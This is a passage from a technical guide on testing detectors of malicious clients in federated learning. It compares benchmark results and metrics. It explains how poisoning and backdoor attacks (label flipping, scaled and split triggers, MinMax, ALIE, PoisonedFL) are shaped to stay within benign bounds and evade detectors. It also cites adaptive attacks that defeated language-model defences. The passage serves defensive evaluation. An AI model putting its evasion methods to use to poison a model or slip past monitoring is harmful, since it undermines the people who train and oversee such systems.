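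In label flipping, a client changes the labels in its data and then trains as instructed. It may assign labels at random, reverse their order (0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8), or change them all to one target label. The resulting update has an ordinary length, so length checks miss it. FLDetector is weak against any attack that only poisons data. The clearest signs are in the last-layer parameters that separate the swapped classes. FoolsGold, a defence that compares clients mainly by those parameters, should detect the attack, and so should a detector that tests each client's model on reference data.

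In a scaled backdoor, the malicious client magnifies its update so that honest updates don't dilute the backdoor, but this makes the update abnormally long. In BackFed, when all the attackers scaled their updates in a single round, the trigger worked on 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under plain averaging and on none under norm-bounding. Against attackers who didn't scale and took part at random, norm-bounding reduced the success rate only from 58 to 49 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that papers on scaling often assume secure aggregation, although more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed don't use it. Scaling is thus best suited to systems where no detector could examine single updates.

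The attacker can instead split the trigger among the malicious clients. Each update then carries less of the backdoor and the malicious updates resemble one another less, which should make the attack difficult to catch for detectors that look for a group of similar clients. The split attack may be less stealthy than its reputation suggests, though. In BackFed, FLAME caught 36 per cent of malicious updates from the split version on CIFAR-10, compared with 12 per cent from the ordinary one. On FEMNIST, it caught 79 per cent compared with 69 per cent.

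The remaining class keeps malicious updates within the spread of the benign ones. In one version, called MinMax, the malicious update may be no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other:

$$\max_j \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_j \rVert \;\le\; \max_{j,k} \lVert \Delta_j - \Delta_k \rVert$$

Here $j$ and $k$ index the benign clients. If a detector flags clients by their greatest distance from a benign update, any threshold low enough to flag this attacker also flags at least one benign client. MinSum limits the sum of squared distances in the same way. ALIE ("a little is enough") keeps each parameter within a set number of standard deviations of the benign average.

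These limits loosen as clients' data diverge. In FLPoison, with MNIST and FedSGD, average accuracy under MinMax fell from 87 per cent with similar data to 28 per cent with uneven data. Under random noise, which has no such limit, average accuracy rose from 58 to 66 per cent.

| Attack | What the malicious client does | What is abnormal | Detectors that should notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Sends random numbers | Distance from other updates; direction unrelated to training | Those comparing clients' distances, using past updates or using reference data |
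| Sign flipping | Reverses an honest update | Direction | Those comparing angles or using reference data |
| Label flipping | Trains on wrong labels | Last-layer parameters of the affected classes | Those examining the last layer or using reference data |
| Scaled backdoor | Trains on the trigger and magnifies the update | Length | Those measuring length or distance |
| Split backdoor | Trains on a fragment of the trigger | A slight shift towards the target class, shared among several clients | Those examining the last layer or the model's outputs |
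| Within the benign spread | Does as much harm as a distance limit allows | Effect on the model; attackers may resemble one another | Those using reference data or looking for near-identical clients |

The last column contains predictions, and a result that contradicts them deserves investigation. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) reports that DeepSight, a detector that clusters clients by their last layers and outputs, flagged nobody in any of 18 combinations of attack, dataset and data partition. In BackFed, the same method caught 94 per cent of malicious updates on FEMNIST under three of five backdoors. The settings differed, but a detector that never flags anything may be misconfigured. An easy way to check is to attack with very strong random noise, which almost any working detector should catch.

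### Checking that each attack does harm

Before measuring detection, the tester should run every attack with the detector switched off and everything else unchanged. For an untargeted attack, the harm is the loss of accuracy compared with a clean run, the measure used in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023):

$$H = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attack}}$$

For a backdoor, the harm from poisoning is the attack success rate minus the rate at which the same trigger succeeds on a model from a clean run. The subtraction is needed because some triggers work without poisoning. IBA, a backdoor attack that trains a network to generate its triggers, succeeded on BackFed's CIFAR-10 model up to 60 per cent of the time before the first malicious update. Poisoning therefore accounts for perhaps 40 points of its later 100 per cent success rate.

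IBA also shows why a high success rate doesn't prove that detection failed. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, caught 82 per cent of IBA's malicious updates, and 82 per cent of the updates it flagged were malicious. It was again told the number of malicious updates in advance. The trigger still worked every time, either because the few malicious updates the detector missed were enough or because the trigger needed little poisoning of the model. The detector's figures were almost the same for the other four backdoors, although Dao and colleagues conclude that attacks like IBA reduce every detector to nearly random performance.

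FLPoison's results show how much the harm from one attack can vary between datasets. These are average accuracies over all its defences and settings:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| MinMax | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic (copies one benign update) | 93.7% | 65.5% |

ALIE lowered accuracy by 37 points on MNIST but by only one point on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect on CIFAR-10 to the standard formula for setting the attack's strength, which gives too small a value there. A tester who copied that setting could report that a detector had missed a sophisticated attack when the attack had done almost nothing. Measuring the attack's effect requires a run with the detector off. An average over defences can't replace that run, because a defence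 may have blocked the attack.

How much damage an attack does is separate from how hard it is to detect. Random noise can ruin a model if the server lets it through, and still be the easiest attack to detect. So the table's CIFAR-10 results, in which the simplest attacks were among the most damaging, don't necessarily contradict Khan and colleagues, who criticise papers for testing only simple attacks.

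A detector that misses a damaging attack has failed at its main task. Missing a harmless attack may be better than lowering the threshold enough to catch it, since that might cause too many false alarms. Catching a harmless attack may help the operator expel an attacker, but it is weak evidence that the detector would catch a damaging one. For example, the split backdoor that FLAME caught so often on FEMNIST almost never worked there even without a defence.

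A programming error can also make an attack harmless or unrealistically strong. Dao and colleagues found that most implementations added the trigger after normalising the image, whereas a real attacker can alter only the original image. Correcting a different error in the published code of A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training, weakened the attack considerably.

If the real server also limits the length of updates, the tester should measure the attack's harm both under plain averaging and with that limit applied. Shejwalkar and colleagues showed that a simple defence can remove most of the harm from untargeted attacks by itself.

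Measuring harm only in the final round can also mislead. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's effectiveness, its stability over time and how much it lowers ordinary accuracy together. In BackFed, after attacks on an undefended server ended, a fixed trigger kept working on more than half of inputs for 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 48 on FEMNIST. A single measurement 100 rounds after the attack would have made the same attack look successful on CIFAR-10 and unsuccessful on FEMNIST.

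### Plotting detection against harm

Every attack has a setting for its strength, such as $\sigma$ for noise, $\lambda$ for sign flipping, or the share of labels changed. A stronger attack does more damage and is usually easier to detect, so an evaluator who tests only one strength can make a detector look good or bad almost at will. Testing several strengths and plotting the TPR against the harm measured with the detector off avoids this problem.

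Suppose a detector in Federation A has an FPR of 5 per cent, and the 20 malicious organisations use label flipping. The figures are invented:

| Labels changed | Harm with detector off | TPR | Harm with detector on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 5% | 0 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 8% | 1 point |
| 25% | 4 points | 20% | 3 points |
| 50% | 9 points | 75% | 2 points |
| 100% | 20 points | 98% | 0.5 points |

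The plot shows the harm with the detector off on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve starts at 5 per cent and reaches 98 per cent at 20 points of harm. A better detector's curve would rise at a lower level of harm. This detector's weak spot is around 4 points of harm, where it misses four attackers in five. A test that changed every label would have missed this weak spot. A second curve, showing the harm that remains with the detector on, peaks at the same attack strength.

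The 0 per cent row is a control. With no labels changed, the "malicious" clients are honest, so the detector should flag them about as often as other clients. Random noise has no equivalent control, because at $\sigma = 0$ the client sends an empty update rather than an honest one. Untargeted attacks and backdoors need separate plots, because a point of lost accuracy isn't comparable to a point of attack success.

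### Start round and occasional attacks

A detector that learns during the early rounds, as SafeFL does, has an easier task if the attack starts afterwards. The tester should therefore run each attack both from round 1 and from after the learning period. Starting attacks late, as BackFed does, tests whether an attacker can plant a backdoor in a finished model, but not whether the attacker can corrupt what a detector learns.

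The start round can also change the error rates without changing how well the detector works. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated 20 clients, six of them malicious, on Fashion-MNIST for 100 rounds, and started A3FL at different times. Multi-Krum kept 13 updates in each round and rejected seven:

| Attack starts in round | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 7% |
| 30 | 99% | 18% |
| 60 | 98% | 26% |

The larger number of rounds without an attack explains why the FPR rises with a later start better than their explanation, which is that the attacker has more time to blend in with benign clients. In a round with six attackers, a rule that rejects seven of 20 updates and catches every attacker wrongly rejects one of the 14 benign updates, or 7 per cent. In a round without an attack, all seven rejections are mistakes, or 35 per cent of the 20 benign updates. If each attack lasted until round 100, pooling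 the updates from all 100 rounds gives an FPR of 18 per cent for a start in round 30 and 26 per cent for a start in round 60. Reporting the FPR separately for rounds with and without attacks would avoid the confusion.

Attacking only occasionally can protect an attacker from detectors that accumulate evidence about each client. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) analyses such detectors when a client takes part in each round with probability $q$. Suppose the detector reduces every update to one number, in which honest updates vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attack adds a shift $b$. Averaging $m$ observations reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If the attacker attacks in only a share $a$ of its rounds, the average shift falls to $ab$. For the shift to stand $z$ standard deviations above the noise, the detector needs about

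$$T \approx \frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{z\sigma}{ab}\right)^2$$

rounds. With $z = 3$ and $b = \sigma$, that is nine rounds in Federation A for an attacker who never pauses, but 900 for one who attacks in a tenth of rounds. The attacker sends a tenth as many malicious updates and stays hidden a hundred times as long. In Federation B, where a phone takes part once in 2,000 rounds on average, even a constant attacker would remain hidden for about 18,000 rounds.

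The paper concludes that per-client detectors fail when clients participate only occasionally. This is convincing for detectors that average a client's updates over rounds, but a detector that reacts to a single extreme update works almost as well when the attacker skips rounds. A reasonable test has malicious clients attack in each round with a fixed probability, and repeats this for probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

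### Cooperation between attackers

Malicious clients may share training data, which can change both how much harm they do and how easily they are detected. BackFed tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two techniques meant to make backdoors last longer, and found that their effectiveness depended on whether the attackers trained on the same data. When the data differed, the attackers' updates pointed in different directions and the backdoor faded more easily. Shared data makes malicious updates more alike, which helps a detector that looks for suspiciously similar clients and hinders one that looks for isolated clients. The tester should run the attacks with both shared and different data in Federation A. In Federation B, two attackers appear together in only about one of every 1,000 rounds, so a detector that compares clients within a round can almost never compare two attackers.

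Some attacks also require the attacker to know what the benign clients are sending. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest benign client and might miss the upload deadline. Computing the malicious update can also take a long time. In FLPoison, an attack designed to get past Krum took 97 times as long as normal training. Tests that give the attacker knowledge of the benign updates are still useful as a worst case, provided the report labels them as such.

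The set of attacks should include at least one mixture, in which some malicious clients use one attack and the rest use another. On CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues found that FLDetector classified every client correctly under a scaled backdoor attack and 89 per cent of clients correctly under a split one. When some malicious clients used one attack and some the other, its accuracy fell to 69 per cent. Since 30 per cent of the clients were malicious, a detector that flagged nobody would have scored 70 per cent. One possible reason for the drop is that FLDetector divides clients into two clusters, while honest clients and two kinds of attackers may form three.

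### One detector under three attacks

Bouchiha and Blanc's study concerns federations that are open to anyone and that use reputation scores to choose participants. If a detector misses a certain attack, those who use it build up a good reputation, so the study measures the detection rates of several defences attack by attack. One of them, AutoDFL, scores each update by how much it improves the model on the server's validation data, and rejects the lowest scorers. With similar data on all clients, its rates were:

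| Attack | Traffic signs (TPR / FPR) | Fashion-MNIST (TPR / FPR) | CIFAR-10 (TPR / FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin (backdoor) | 18% / 31% | 86% / 26% | 93% / 25% |
| A3FL (backdoor) | 49% / 29% | 92% / 26% | 98% / 24% |
| OMP (untargeted) | 85% / 6% | 99% / 0.3% | 99.8% / 0.1% |

On traffic signs, AutoDFL's TPR ranged from 18 to 85 per cent, depending on the attack. It makes sense that it caught untargeted attacks more often than backdoors, because an untargeted attack lowers accuracy on the validation data and a backdoor hardly changes it. The misses mattered, since the backdoors succeeded almost every time there. AutoDFL caught most of the same backdoors on CIFAR-10, so backdoors can sometimes leave a detectable signal. But when the clients' data became uneven, its TPR for the A3FL backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell from 98 to 53 per cent.

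The FPR column is much less informative. OMP ran throughout training, whereas the backdoors ran only during a window, by default rounds 60 to 80. The published rates for traffic signs fit a detector that flagged exactly six clients in every round. All of that detector's flags outside the window would be false, so its FPR would lie between 25 and 32 per cent however well it detected the backdoor. The difference in schedule may also affect the TPR comparison, because the backdoors attacked only a partly trained model, whereas OMP also attacked an untrained one. To isolate the effect of the attack type, the tester should give every attack the same schedule.

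### Why averages hide failures

BackFed's FEMNIST results show what an average can conceal. The table gives each backdoor's success rate under plain averaging and the share of malicious updates that two detectors caught:

| Backdoor | Success without a defence | Caught by FLAME | Caught by DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split trigger | 0.2% | 79% | 94% |
| A3FL | 60% | 63% | 94% |
| Fixed trigger | 65% | 69% | 94% |
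| Edge-case (rare, unusual inputs) | 92% | 7% | 57% |
| IBA | 98% | 1% | 31% |
| Average of the five | | 44% | 74% |

On average, FLAME caught nearly half of malicious updates, but it caught most of those from the weaker attacks and almost none from the two that did the most damage. Its FPR in attack-free rounds was 39 per cent, so it was far more likely to flag an honest phone than one running IBA. Excluding the harmless split trigger lowers both averages, to 35 and 69 per cent.

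An average over attacks depends on which attacks the tester included. Adding three more versions of random noise would raise most detectors' averages without improving any detector. Averaging also gives every attack equal weight, as if attackers chose their methods at random, when a real attacker would prefer one that works.

The same problem arises when comparing defences. Against FLPoison's model-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 72 per cent with FLTrust and 60 per cent with Krum. Its backdoor and label-flipping attacks had an average success rate of 46 per cent against FLTrust and 9 per cent against Krum. Neither defence was better against both kinds of attack, so a combined score would mostly reflect how many attacks of each kind the benchmark included.

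It is better to report the results for every attack and use the worst as the headline figure. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust aggregation, runs all the chosen attacks, records the model's highest accuracy under each, and reports the lowest of these values. For a detector, the equivalent is the lowest TPR among the attacks that passed the harm check. On the FEMNIST figures, that is 1 per cent for FLAME and 31 per cent for DeepSight.

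The worst case covers only the attacks in the set. With many attacks and few runs, the lowest value may also be partly bad luck, so the tester should repeat the worst attack with new random seeds before quoting the result. The tester should also report the FPR alongside it. BackdoorIndicator, another detector in BackFed, caught at least 24 per cent of malicious updates under every FEMNIST backdoor, a far better minimum than FLAME's, but it flagged 99 per cent of benign updates in attack-free rounds.

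## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who knows how the detector works can design an attack to evade it, rather than choose from a fixed set. This is called an adaptive attack.

Suppose a detector in Federation A flags every update longer than 2 units, and honest updates have lengths between 1 and 2. An attacker using a scaled backdoor sends updates of length 100, and the detector catches all of them without flagging any honest updates. An attacker who knows the limit sends updates just under 2 units long, and the detector catches none. The first result was correct, but the tester could not have predicted the second from it.

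The second attacker matters only if such short updates can do enough harm. Under plain averaging with equal weights, 20 attackers among 100 clients, each sending an update of length at most 2, can move the model by at most $20 \times 2 / 100 = 0.4$ units per round. If the 80 honest clients all sent updates of length 1.5 in the same direction, they would move it by 1.2 units. The attackers could then cancel at most a third of the honest clients' progress.

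In general, let $s(\Delta)$ be the suspicion score of an update $\Delta$, $\tau$ the threshold and $H(\Delta)$ the harm the update does. A fixed attack tests particular updates, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the most harmful update that the detector won't flag:

$$H^*(\tau) = \max_{\Delta:\ s(\Delta) \le \tau} H(\Delta)$$

When this maximum is small, the detector protects the model even if it never flags the attacker. Nobody can compute the maximum for a real neural network, so the tester has to search for it, and the best attack found gives only a lower bound. Finding a harmful attack therefore shows that the detector doesn't protect the model, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

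Results on fixed attacks don't even predict one another. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, ran FLDetector against seven existing attacks and one of their own, PoisonedFL. These are the final models' error rates:

| Dataset | No attack | ALIE | MinMax | MinSum | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.7% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 90.0% |
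| Fashion-MNIST | 20.6% | 20.7% | 22.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Purchase | 16.7% | 37.1% | 100.0% | 38.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FEMNIST | 30.0% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 91.3% |

The other four attacks had no measurable effect on any dataset. One of them was the only untargeted attack in FLDetector's original evaluation, so a tester would have called the detector excellent or useless depending on whether they chose that attack or MinSum. The server drew only 10 per cent of clients per round, which may have hampered FLDetector because it needs each client's previous update.

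The same problem occurs outside federated learning. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the papers proposing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What the attacker knows and how much effort it may spend

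Papers often describe an attacker as having "full" or "partial" knowledge, but they define these terms differently. In *SecureAFL* (2026), which proposes a defence for training in which clients send updates at different times, both kinds of attacker know the server's defence, and only the full-knowledge attacker sees every client's update. For Dou and colleagues, a partial-knowledge attacker knows only the malicious clients' own models and data. It is clearer to list what the attacker knows:

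| Attacker | Knows the defence | Sees honest clients' updates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, adaptive test of FLDetector | Yes | No |
| Khan and colleagues, adaptive test of FLDetector | Yes | Yes |
| Dou and colleagues, full knowledge | Aggregation rule | Yes |
| *SecureAFL*, partial knowledge | Yes | No |
| Xie and colleagues, PoisonedFL | No | No |

An attacker can know a detector's rule without knowing its threshold. FLDetector's threshold, for example, depends on every client's score, so an attacker who can't see the honest updates has to estimate it. The tester should state whether the attacker receives the actual threshold or an estimate, and what data any estimate uses.

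The server may hold secrets, such as FLTrust's root dataset. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design but not its keys. The tester should likewise let the attacker know the detection procedure and its default settings, and withhold only what the operator could realistically keep secret. Another run with these secrets revealed would show how much the detector depends on their secrecy.

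Attackers also learn from what happens during training. PoisonedFL starts with no knowledge of the defence, but malicious clients receive the shared model from the server, and the attack adjusts its strength according to how that model has changed. An attacker would receive the model 1,000 times in Federation A but only about 50 times in Federation B, usually on a different phone each time.

The tester should specify the attacker's effort as the number of attack configurations tried and the computing time for each. Nasr and colleagues argue against tight limits on this effort, since a defence that fails after a day of computing on a GPU cluster isn't secure. In federated learning, the deadline for sending an update limits how much an attacker can compute within a round, but the attacker can rehearse beforehand on a simulated federation for as long as it likes.

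How the detector treats flagged clients determines how many attempts an attacker gets in the real federation. FLDetector permanently removes them, so each malicious organisation can be caught only once. SafeFL ignores a flagged client for only one round, so an attacker could try something different in each of 1,000 rounds.

A specification for Federation A might read: "The attacker controls 20 organisations, knows the detection rule and its default settings, sees only its own clients' updates, and may try 200 configurations on public data." The tester can then repeat the test for the worst case, in which the attacker also sees the honest clients' updates.

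### The original adaptive test of FLDetector

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector against an attacker who knew the detection rule and tried to keep malicious updates close to what the server would predict. A single setting controlled how much harm the attacker gave up to avoid detection. Since the attacker couldn't see the honest clients' data, it estimated the server's prediction from its own data.

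The published results cover a scaled backdoor on CIFAR-10, with 28 malicious clients out of 100 and median aggregation. As the attacker put more weight on evasion, FLDetector classified fewer clients correctly, but the attack success rate stayed low. Zhang and colleagues explain that the malicious updates became less effective as they became harder to detect, and conclude that FLDetector withstands adaptive attacks.

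This is reasonable evidence about the scaled backdoor, but that attack was a poor one to adapt. It relies on very large updates, so it loses most of its strength when the attacker has to keep them close to an honest prediction. In the fixed tests with the same dataset and aggregation rule, FLDetector classified every client correctly under this attack, but under a backdoor version of ALIE it missed 7 per cent of malicious clients and flagged 15 per cent of benign ones. Adapting the ALIE backdoor, which was already the closest to succeeding, would have been a harder test.

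The test also doesn't show why the backdoor failed. The updates designed to evade FLDetector may have been harmless, or FLDetector may still have caught enough attackers for the median to counteract the rest. Running the same updates with FLDetector switched off would have distinguished these explanations.

### The 2025 re-test

Khan and colleagues designed an untargeted attack in which malicious clients keep their updates close enough to FLDetector's predictions to avoid suspicion. Their attacker could also see the honest clients' updates. Each cell gives the FPR and then the FNR, in per cent:

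| Malicious share | Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FedSGD | 40 / 100 | 52 / 40 | 21 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 5% | FedAvg | 2 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 13 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 10% | FedSGD | 39 / 100 | 56 / 60 | 37 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 10% | FedAvg | 2 / 100 | 2 / 100 | 23 / 67 | 0 / 100 |
| 15% | FedSGD | 48 / 80 | 54 / 30 | 35 / 35 | 0 / 100 |
| 15% | FedAvg | 2 / 100 | 5 / 100 | 18 / 67 | 0 / 100 |
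| 20% | FedSGD | 45 / 100 | 62 / 30 | 35 / 33 | 0 / 100 |
| 20% | FedAvg | 1 / 100 | 6 / 100 | 17 / 67 | 0 / 100 |

On MNIST with FedAvg and 20 per cent malicious clients, FLDetector caught none of the 20 attackers using the new attack and wrongly flagged about one of the 80 honest clients. In the same researchers' tests with a fixed attack, it made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so the new attack made detection much worse on both datasets.

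Khan and colleagues write that the FNR was above zero in every case except one, but their table has two zeros, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, at 5 and 10 per cent malicious clients. Some of the other entries can't come from single runs. With 10 malicious clients, for example, the FNR of one run can be 60 or 70 per cent but not 67. If the 67s are averages over three runs, FLDetector may have missed every attacker in two of them and caught every attacker in the third, and an operator would want to know whether that happened.

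The FEMNIST column can't show whether adapting the attack helps it evade detection, because FLDetector also missed every attacker there under the fixed attack. Excluding that column, FLDetector missed every attacker in 12 of 24 cases, nine of them with FedAvg.

The high FPRs under FedSGD need a different explanation from the paper's, which is that malicious updates resemble benign ones. FLDetector flags the higher-scoring cluster of clients, and once the attackers' scores are low, that cluster may consist of honest clients with unusual data. If so, FLDetector would flag many honest clients even without an attack. It did so in Dou and colleagues' clean runs on MNIST, but their clean runs on FEMNIST don't fit this explanation. A clean run in the re-test would have settled the question.

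Flagging honest clients by mistake can also help the attacker. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20 per cent malicious clients, FLDetector would have removed 36 honest clients and no attackers, raising the attackers' share of the federation from 20 to 31 per cent.

### Why the two tests reached different conclusions

In both tests, an attacker who knew the rule could reduce detection. Zhang and colleagues still judged FLDetector effective because the backdoor didn't work, while Khan and colleagues judged it by whether it flagged the right clients. The attackers also differed in their aims and in whether they could see honest clients' updates.

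The clearest failures in the re-test came with FedAvg, which the original test didn't use. The 2022 paper also has results labelled "FedAvg", but there the label means plain averaging of updates from one gradient step per client, which is closer to FedSGD in the re-test. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, the closest match to the original test, FLDetector still caught at least 65 per cent of attackers, but it also flagged 21 to 37 per cent of honest clients.

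Khan and colleagues report no model accuracy for the undetected updates, so the re-test does not show that those updates damaged the model. They estimate the consequences with FedRecover, a method that repairs a poisoned model after a detector has identified the attackers. On FEMNIST, with both the FPR and the FNR set to 30 per cent, the repaired model reached 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for an unattacked model. But they chose these error rates by hand, and elsewhere they report only 74 per cent accuracy after repair, apparently without any detection errors. The errors may therefore account for about 7 of the 15 percentage points lost.

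The original test thus supports only the claim that one backdoor lost its effect when the attacker tried to hide it. The re-test shows that FLDetector's near-perfect results against fixed attacks don't carry over to a well-informed attacker. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence that an attacker can both get past FLDetector and ruin the model, since PoisonedFL raised the model's error rate to 90 per cent or more on all five datasets. They didn't publish FLDetector's error rates in those runs, so it isn't clear how many attackers it missed.

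### Recognising a weak adaptive test

An attack labelled "adaptive" in a results table may not have been designed for the detector under test. Dou and colleagues, for example, took their "adaptive attack" from earlier work and ran it against nine detectors, which use quite different scores. Under this attack, FLDetector classified 78 per cent of MNIST clients correctly, and the model's accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in a clean run. This is useful evidence about a strong general attack, but an attacker who used FLDetector's actual score might do better. To check that an attack targets the detector's score, the tester can record the malicious clients' suspicion scores and confirm that they fall as the attacker puts more weight on evasion.

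Withstanding a single adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. For example, *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies whether an outsider can infer what data a language model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) was trained on. It scores attackers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One defence reduced a naive attacker's score to 0.55, but a first adaptive attack raised it to 0.65 and a second, using a different statistic, raised it to 0.69. Testing only the first adaptive attack would have underestimated the leak.

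Ideally, the person searching for attacks that defeat a detector should want to find one. Defenders who test their own detectors have a reason to stop early, since each further attempt can only make the result worse. Xie and colleagues had the opposite incentive because they were testing their own attack, PoisonedFL. They designed a new detector specifically for PoisonedFL, then modified the attack so that it defeated that detector too and remained nearly as effective.

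Tests against an attacker who knows the detector most often omit a check of whether the updates that evade detection do any harm. A malicious client can evade every detector by sending exactly what an honest client would send, but it then does no more harm than an honest client. A report of evasion should therefore apply the harm check from the fixed attacks to the updates that evaded detection.

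### Reporting the most harm at each detection rate

An adaptive search produces many attacks, each with its own TPR and harm. The tester can summarise them by giving the most harm that any attempt $i$ achieved while the TPR stayed at or below some level $r$:

$$H_{\max}(r) = \max_{i:\ \text{TPR}_i \le r} H_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the harm with the detector switched on. Take the invented detector from the previous section, with an FPR of 5 per cent, and suppose that four adaptive attempts gave these results:

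| Attempt | TPR | Harm with detector on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 8% | 4 points |
| 3 | 35% | 7 points |
| 4 | 90% | 1 point |

Attacks designed with knowledge of the detector did at most 4 points of harm with a TPR of up to 10 per cent, and 7 points with a TPR of up to 50 per cent. Label flipping at various strengths did 1 and 3 points of harm at the same levels, so knowledge of the detector more than doubled the damage. Reporting only attempt 1 would make the detector look useless but the attack harmless, while reporting only attempt 4 would make the detector look excellent.

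The maximum can only rise as the tester tries more attacks, so the report should include the number of attempts. It should also include the FPR during the attack, because an attacker may do harm by getting honest clients removed. As with fixed attacks, the report should give separate figures for backdoors and untargeted attacks.

### Why fixed attacks are still useful

Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare between detectors. If one detector loses 4 points of accuracy and another loses 7, the second may have been tested by someone more skilful. Fixed attacks avoid this problem. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) ran the same six attacks on several detectors, with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious, and *FLAegis* (2025) reports detection results for the same six.

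Shared attacks can also reveal weaknesses that a detector's inventors missed. Dou and colleagues reported that, in their main tests, SafeFL-CL classified at least 94 per cent of clients correctly under every attack. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* reported that SafeFL's detection accuracy on one dataset fell below 70 per cent under most of the six attacks when few clients were malicious. On a synthetic dataset with 40 per cent malicious clients, the final model's accuracy under the ALIE attack was about 37 per cent with SafeFL and about 90 per cent with the paper's own defence.

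Many real attackers may also know little about the detector. An employee at one of Federation A's organisations might swap some labels, or someone might run published attack code unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that research often gives attackers unrealistic powers. For an operator mainly concerned about careless or poorly informed attackers, testing with fixed attacks may give the better estimate of everyday performance.

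Fixed attacks can also be used to check the adaptive test. An attacker who knows the detector can still use any fixed attack, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as much harm as the best fixed one under the same conditions. If it does less, the tester hasn't searched hard enough.

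## Choosing the metrics

The TPR and FPR measure how often a detector flags malicious and benign cases. An operator usually wants to know more, such as how many flags are correct, how long an attacker remains active or whether the final model works. The answers also depend on the federation, so the same TPR and FPR can be excellent in one federation and useless in another.

### Precision and the share of malicious cases

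Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. If $\pi$ is the malicious share of all cases,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Take a detector with a TPR of 95 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent. The tester counts clients in Federation A and updates over 1,000 rounds in Federation B:

| | Federation A (clients) | Federation B (updates) |
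|---|---|---|
| Malicious cases | 20 | 50 |
| Benign cases | 80 | 49,950 |
| Correct flags, on average | 19 | 47.5 |
| False flags, on average | 0.8 | 499.5 |
| Precision | 96% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 80% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Federation B has 999 benign updates for every malicious one, so an FPR of 1 per cent produces about ten false flags per malicious update. The detector would need an FPR of about 0.1 per cent to reach a precision of 50 per cent there, and about 0.01 per cent to reach 90 per cent.

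How much low precision matters depends on what the server does with flagged updates. If Federation B's server only leaves them out of one round, it loses 1 per cent of its honest updates, which hardly slows training. But if it bans the phones that sent them, it bans about ten honest users for each attacker.

Averaging precision over several attacks can distort it. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) tested a detector for federations without a central server, where small committees of clients check the size and direction of one another's updates. With 4 of 20 clients malicious and data unevenly distributed, PoCQ's precision was 100 per cent under sign flipping and zero under ALIE, and the average over five attacks was 58 per cent. But under ALIE it flagged almost nothing, and its published FPR corresponds to about one false flag in 50 rounds. That flag had as much weight in the average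 as roughly 180 correct flags under sign flipping. Pooling the flags from all five attacks gives a precision of about 90 per cent.

### Accuracy and F1

Detection accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor metric when attackers are rare. In Federation B, a detector that flags nobody is 99.9 per cent accurate and scores higher than the useful detector in the table.

Dou and colleagues nevertheless use accuracy as a main metric. They found, for example, that SafeFL's accuracy rose with the number of stored models used to make its synthetic data and levelled off at about 25 models. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the extra models helped SafeFL catch more attackers or flag fewer honest clients.

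F1 combines precision and the TPR (also called recall) into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or TPR is low, so a detector can't get a good F1 by flagging nobody. It suits comparisons between detectors in the same federation when a missed attacker and a false flag matter about equally. It is unsuitable for comparing results across federations because the F1 from flagging everybody depends on the proportion of clients or updates that are malicious. That baseline is 0.33 in Federation A and 0.002 for updates in Federation B. In the test by Parsa and colleagues with 40 per cent malicious clients, FedLAW's precision and TPR correspond to an F1 of 0.87, but flagging all 200 clients would have scored 0.57.

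### Curves over all thresholds

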